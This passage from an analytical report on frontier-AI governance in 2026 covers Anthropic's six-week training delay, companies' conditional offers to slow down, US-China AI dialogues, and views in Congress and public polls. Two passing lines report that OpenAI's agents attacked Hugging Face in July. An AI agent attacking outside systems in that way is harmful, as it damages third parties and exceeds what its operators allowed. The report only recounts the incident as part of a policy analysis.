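On 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei came closer to meeting Sacks's challenge in a sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company would also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to make future models more capable.

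Amodei wanted the law to require every developer to wait 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself*. If the length of task that AI can handle doubles every four months, a 14-day wait is about a ninth of a doubling, and a wait of 60 to 90 days is half to three-quarters of one. Either would slow progress by less than the full length of the wait, because researchers could keep using the previous model.

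Outsiders cannot easily check any of this. The Tech Trenches post notes that only Anthropic knew the original November date, and that Anthropic decides which research counts as safety work and is therefore exempt from the 14-day rule. Anthropic also kept releasing products, including two new models ten days before its shares were listed. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) adds that smaller-scale research continued during the delay, which Amodei acknowledged would make up for some of the lost time.

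The delay probably did happen, though, because Anthropic had already told investors in its October prospectus that it had put off pretraining for more than a month, and a false statement there carries legal risk. Securities law gives outsiders some assurance about what a listed company has done, which the charters and policies never gave, but it does not oblige the company to do it again. METR has been assessing the company since October and could in principle provide a check that doesn't depend on Anthropic's word.

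Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded within hours by proposing flexible limits on how far superintelligence could exceed human ability. The accounts published that week include no announcement from them of a matching delay.

| Offer | Conditions | Who could enforce it | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI stops competing with a safer project (2018) | Rival close to AGI and safety-conscious, in OpenAI's view | Nobody | Missing from the April 2026 principles |
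| Microsoft's rights exclude AGI (2019) | OpenAI's board, later a panel, finds that AGI has arrived | Either company, in court | Replaced by dates in 2030 and 2032 |
| Anthropic pauses if safeguards fall behind (2023) | None at first | Nobody outside Anthropic | Dropped in February 2026 |
| OpenAI gives up 5% of its shares | Rivals do the same and Congress approves | Depends on the law | No deal reported |
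| Anthropic puts 5% of its shares in its own fund | Stockholders approve | Mainly Anthropic's board | Announced, with terms to follow |
| Outside evaluators inside the company | None | Evaluators can publish what they find | METR at work in Anthropic; OpenAI has promised to follow |
| Six-week delay and 14-day wait | None | Anthropic | In effect |
| An industry-wide slowdown | Rivals join, Washington permits it, and the lead over China survives | No one yet | No agreement |

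### Coordination, protection or investors

The timing of Amodei's essays would make sense if the companies mainly wanted investors' approval, since one came before the largest share sale in history and the other after it. A six-week delay also cost little, because putting off all future profits by six weeks would lower a company's value by about 1%, by the method used earlier for longer pauses. Anthropic's shares rose 7% or 8% on the day of the essay, but index funds had to buy them that afternoon, so the rise is weak evidence of how investors saw the essay.

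Some companies' decisions do not seem to serve their investors. OpenAI put off its share sale in September, and Altman said the company had too much safety work to do. Amodei has said that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June and probably gave up much of a lead of several months by doing so. This is his own account, but no investor would have asked Anthropic to give up that lead.

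The evidence that companies want protection from regulators and smaller rivals is stronger for OpenAI than for Anthropic. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) critiques OpenAI's proposed federal framework and finds it far more specific about preemption, which would stop states from passing their own AI laws, than about how anyone would test the models. In passages quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, opposes broad preemption and any weakening of companies' liability for harm, both of which a company seeking such protection would ask for.

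Smaller competitors are still right to be wary. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian company Cohere, argued that a few commercially aligned companies should not write the rules "behind an antitrust waiver". Hassabis's plan exempts start-ups, but only until their models reach the frontier, which is when they would begin to threaten the incumbents.

A wish for coordination explains the most, because almost every offer that would require a real sacrifice is conditional on others doing the same, including OpenAI's 5%, Anthropic's June pledge and the September essay. An insincere company that expected its rivals to refuse could make the same offers, so the offers alone cannot show whether a company is sincere. The best evidence of sincerity is what the companies did without conditions. Anthropic's evaluators and short delays are some evidence, but both are small compared with an agreement that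 would hold back a whole generation of models.

The companies have publicly asked for equal limits on competitors, legal permission to talk to each other, and assurance that China will not overtake them. They have not publicly asked for compensation, a veto or a share in a joint project. This may be only because no government has yet proposed to take their models or stop their training.

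## What Washington and Beijing have offered and refused

The companies have asked for equal limits and assurance about China, which only governments can give. The American and Chinese presidents met in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen in 2026. They agreed to talk about the risks of AI, but none of the published outcomes limits its development.

### What the two governments wrote down

Beijing confirmed in May that the two countries would hold a formal dialogue on AI, according to South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026). Both governments published terms after Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), announces a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with the next exchange by November, and a communication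 channel for incidents. (The Trump administration now uses "super intelligence" for AI in general.) *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, gives almost identical terms but calls the talks an "AI Dialogue" and adds that the two armed forces will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

These terms require very little of either side. Officials have a mandate to exchange views, not to negotiate limits. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

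Some people have compared the channel to the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963. The two governments did not agree until 1971 to notify each other of an accident that might detonate a nuclear weapon. The published terms for the AI channel do not require this kind of notice, so a government that lost control of a dangerous system could stay silent without breaking the terms.

### What officials only described

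Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had worked on the channel with Chinese officials before the September summit, said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This could help prepare for a pause agreement, because American and Chinese inspectors would have to interpret test results in the same way. But this was his hope for a meeting that had not happened yet, and he warned against "illusions" about the differences between the two countries.

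Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he first applied the principle to "any military decisions" that AI makes, then to the launch of a "major military operation". The first version would require human involvement in a drone's choice of target, while the second would let the drone choose if a person had ordered the operation.

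Neither version gives the person a right to stop the machine. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told the American broadcaster VOA that without clearly defined limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations. A human might then be involved in name only.

VOA also reported that the understanding did not appear in any written statement released after the talks. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports Xi saying that the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. His reported remarks fit Bessent's account but do not mention military decisions. In November 2024, by contrast, Xi and President Biden agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments published the commitment. The Shenzhen understanding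 covers more but would be easier for either side to deny.

The leaders could agree on written statements when they wanted to. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump, Xi and Russia's Vladimir Putin issued a declaration that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties*.

Trump announced on 20 November that he and Xi would also set up "joint guardrails" for AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted that he gave no details of what they would be, when the two countries would negotiate them or how they would apply.

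| Subject | How it is recorded | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue | Both governments' September texts | A mandate to negotiate limits |
| Incident channel | Both governments' September texts | A definition of an incident and a duty to report one |
| Exchange of testing methods | Bessent's speech | A Chinese commitment |
| Human involvement in military decisions | Bessent's interview | An agreed text |
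| Joint guardrails | Trump's press conference | Any content |

The G20 summit of large economies, due on 14 and 15 December near Miami, is the next chance to fill these gaps. As of early December, Trump was expected to meet Xi there for the fourth time since May, according to Dnews' *Ο Τραμπ δεν αναμένει τον Πούτιν στη Σύνοδο των G20 στη Φλόριντα*, a Greek report based on one by AP. The summit's main themes are deregulation, energy security and new technologies, so a commitment to restrain AI would be a surprise.

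### Trump's objections to slowing

At APEC, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence. He announced the joint guardrails soon afterwards. The two statements are consistent if he mainly objects to an authority above the United States. A time-limited veto would meet that objection, because nothing could bind Washington without its consent while the veto lasted. An agreement between the United States and China that each enforced on its own companies would largely avoid it.

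His argument about the race is harder to answer. Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, quotes him as saying that "whoever wins SI wins". If he means this literally, no payment or share of income could make up for coming second. The closest substitute for winning would be a guaranteed role with a majority of the votes, which MacAskill's plan would give Washington. But that plan offers China only a minority shareholding, so Beijing would have good reason to keep its own programme.

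Trump has also said he would accept "reasonable" rules, but not ones that would destroy "trillions of dollars of value". That sum is plausible, since by the earlier estimate a five-year delay would cost OpenAI and Anthropic about $1 trillion, before counting the firms that supply their chips and data centres. Compensation could satisfy the shareholders, but it would shift the loss to the Treasury, so it would not reassure a president who worries about the country's total loss. A shorter pause with a believable end date would do more to address that concern.

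Bessent also made a defence argument, telling CNBC that any AI-based attack comes from Chinese models and that keeping American laboratories at the frontier is the best protection. The first claim is wrong, since OpenAI's own agents attacked Hugging Face in July. The second is stronger because defenders do need capable systems, and none of the four offers addresses it. Washington would need proof that Chinese developers had stopped too.

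### Beijing's objections

Xi's reported remarks at the two autumn summits call for cooperation on safety but not for slower development. *‘Respect, fairness, reciprocity’*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that he said at the White House that the two countries should draw on each other's strengths in AI rather than guard against each other. Beijing objects mainly to American attempts to hold it back. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese access to advanced chips in overseas data centres, and two Chinese ministries protested.

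Cui Fan, a trade scholar in Beijing, told Global Times that Washington seems to want the two countries to manage risks jointly while it keeps its technological advantage. This is a fair reading of Bessent, who said in the same interview that the United States "must stay ahead". Amodei's September essay would have given Beijing a similar impression, because it proposed a speed limit for both countries and tighter controls on chips for China.

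China already makes a version of this argument about nuclear weapons. Global Times called three-way arms talks neither fair nor realistic while China's arsenal is so much smaller than the American and Russian ones. Freezing every AI developer at its present level would invite the same objection. A cap at today's best level or the enforced tie in Plan A would address that objection, but either would require the United States to give up the lead that Trump wants to keep.

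Chinese policy also favours rapid adoption. A plan issued in August 2025 aims for more than 70% take-up of AI agents and smart devices by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030. The targets are less of an obstacle to a pause than they seem, because people could keep adopting existing models while developers stopped training stronger ones.

A veto suits Beijing best of the four offers. It would protect China from rules written in Washington, and the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues already includes one. Shares in an American project would be less attractive, since Washington could freeze them.

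Chips would probably be the most useful compensation, but their value to China is falling. Nvidia's H200 is the best chip that Chinese companies may buy under licence, and Bessent says they have ordered few while they build their own supply. He thinks China is probably many years behind. Trump wants to sell China only older chips but concedes that it will make its own if America does not sell. Chips would also strengthen China if the deal failed, so Washington would want to deliver them in stages, as Russia delivered fuel to Ukraine.

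Neither government talks as if its position will get worse. Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese state media and commentators thought Washington had asked for AI talks because it feared losing the race. They pointed to AI partnerships China had just formed with 28 countries. Some of the confidence on both sides may be for show, but if it is sincere, each has a reason to wait for better terms. South Africa's parties started to bargain seriously once both concluded that neither could win.

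### Washington's record with its own companies

A company offered a five-year guarantee would consider how the American government has treated companies lately, and Anthropic would have the most to consider. In February, Hegseth labelled it a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The label threatened its business with defence contractors. A federal judge in California blocked the label in March while the case continued, but in April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related designation.

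The government also imposed export controls on Anthropic's models in 2026 and lifted them within weeks. In November, Bessent presented human involvement in military decisions as an achievement of American diplomacy, although this was close to one of the two limits that had got Anthropic into trouble.

On 29 September Anthropic joined OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI in signing a voluntary White House accord on AI safety. Trump called it "almost a constitution". According to AP, the 308-word accord calls for developers to follow safety protocols and set up internal teams to monitor their own progress. The White House did not directly answer AP's questions about how it would check compliance. Sarah Myers West, a former adviser to the Federal Trade Commission, said the accord lacked the specific guidelines in the voluntary commitments companies made under Biden.

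AP's account lists no government promises in return. Signing did not protect the companies from other officials. After the ceremony, the Federal Trade Commission said it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and others over possible harm to consumers.

Longer-standing policy has also been unstable. On the first day of his second term, Trump repealed Biden's executive order on AI, and his administration later cancelled a requirement for developers to share safety test results with the government. In September 2026 he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, but two months later he announced guardrails with Xi.

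A five-year guarantee signed in January 2027 would run until January 2032, three years after Trump's term ends. If a company thought there was a 10% chance each year that Washington would break its promise, the guarantee would have a 59% chance of lasting all five years. At 20% a year, the chance falls to 33%. To be 90% confident, the company would have to put the yearly risk at about 2%, which is hard to justify for any promise that a president can withdraw alone.

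The executive branch made the decisions on the label and the export controls, so they give less reason to doubt a contract for money, which courts would enforce, than a seat that depended on the president's goodwill. A company with friends in the White House might still prefer to rely on those friends, since officials can also reverse decisions in its favour, as they did with the export controls.

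Trump also made one kind of collateral harder to provide when he said on 20 November that he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad. Bostrom, MacAskill, and Patell and Guest all suggest placing some data centres or chips outside the United States, so their proposals would need Trump or a successor to change that policy.

### Congress and the public

Some members of Congress want to go much further than the White House. In November Representative Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. She said this could not wait until 2027. She was responding to an essay by Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, who doubted that people could keep control of systems a thousand times smarter than they are. Her post did not mention paying the companies.

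Senator Bernie Sanders called for a national moratorium on new data centres in December 2025, and some months later proposed public ownership of about half of the leading companies. A 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would have the Energy Department test advanced systems and draw up options for controlling superintelligence, including nationalisation. Nationalisation is the most drastic of these options and would also cost taxpayers the most, because the government must compensate owners for what it seizes.

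Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat, introduced two bills in June 2026 to preserve human accountability and skills in the armed forces. They had not passed by late November. Such a law would do more than an interview to convince Beijing that Washington meant what Bessent described, though it would bind only the United States.

Polls suggest that many Americans would accept slower development. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, published a survey of 2,000 American adults in which 64% said developers should not build superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never build it. Only 5% wanted fast development with little regulation. The 64% overstates support for a permanent ban because it includes people who would accept superhuman AI once it was proven safe.

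In spring 2025, Gallup asked more than 3,000 American adults about the trade-off more directly. It found that 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred faster development even if it meant fewer rules. But keeping rules is a much milder step than halting a technology. Both surveys predate the attack on Hugging Face, which may have changed opinions.

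Neither question mentioned paying companies to stop, and voters who favour a halt might object to the cost. By the earlier estimate, compensating OpenAI and Anthropic for a one-year delay to their profits would cost $245 billion, or about $700 for every American. Congress authorised nearly three times as much for the 2008 bank rescue, which was deeply unpopular even though the government later recovered most of the money. Support might depend on who paid, which a pollster could test by asking about both a levy on AI sales and a payment from general taxes.
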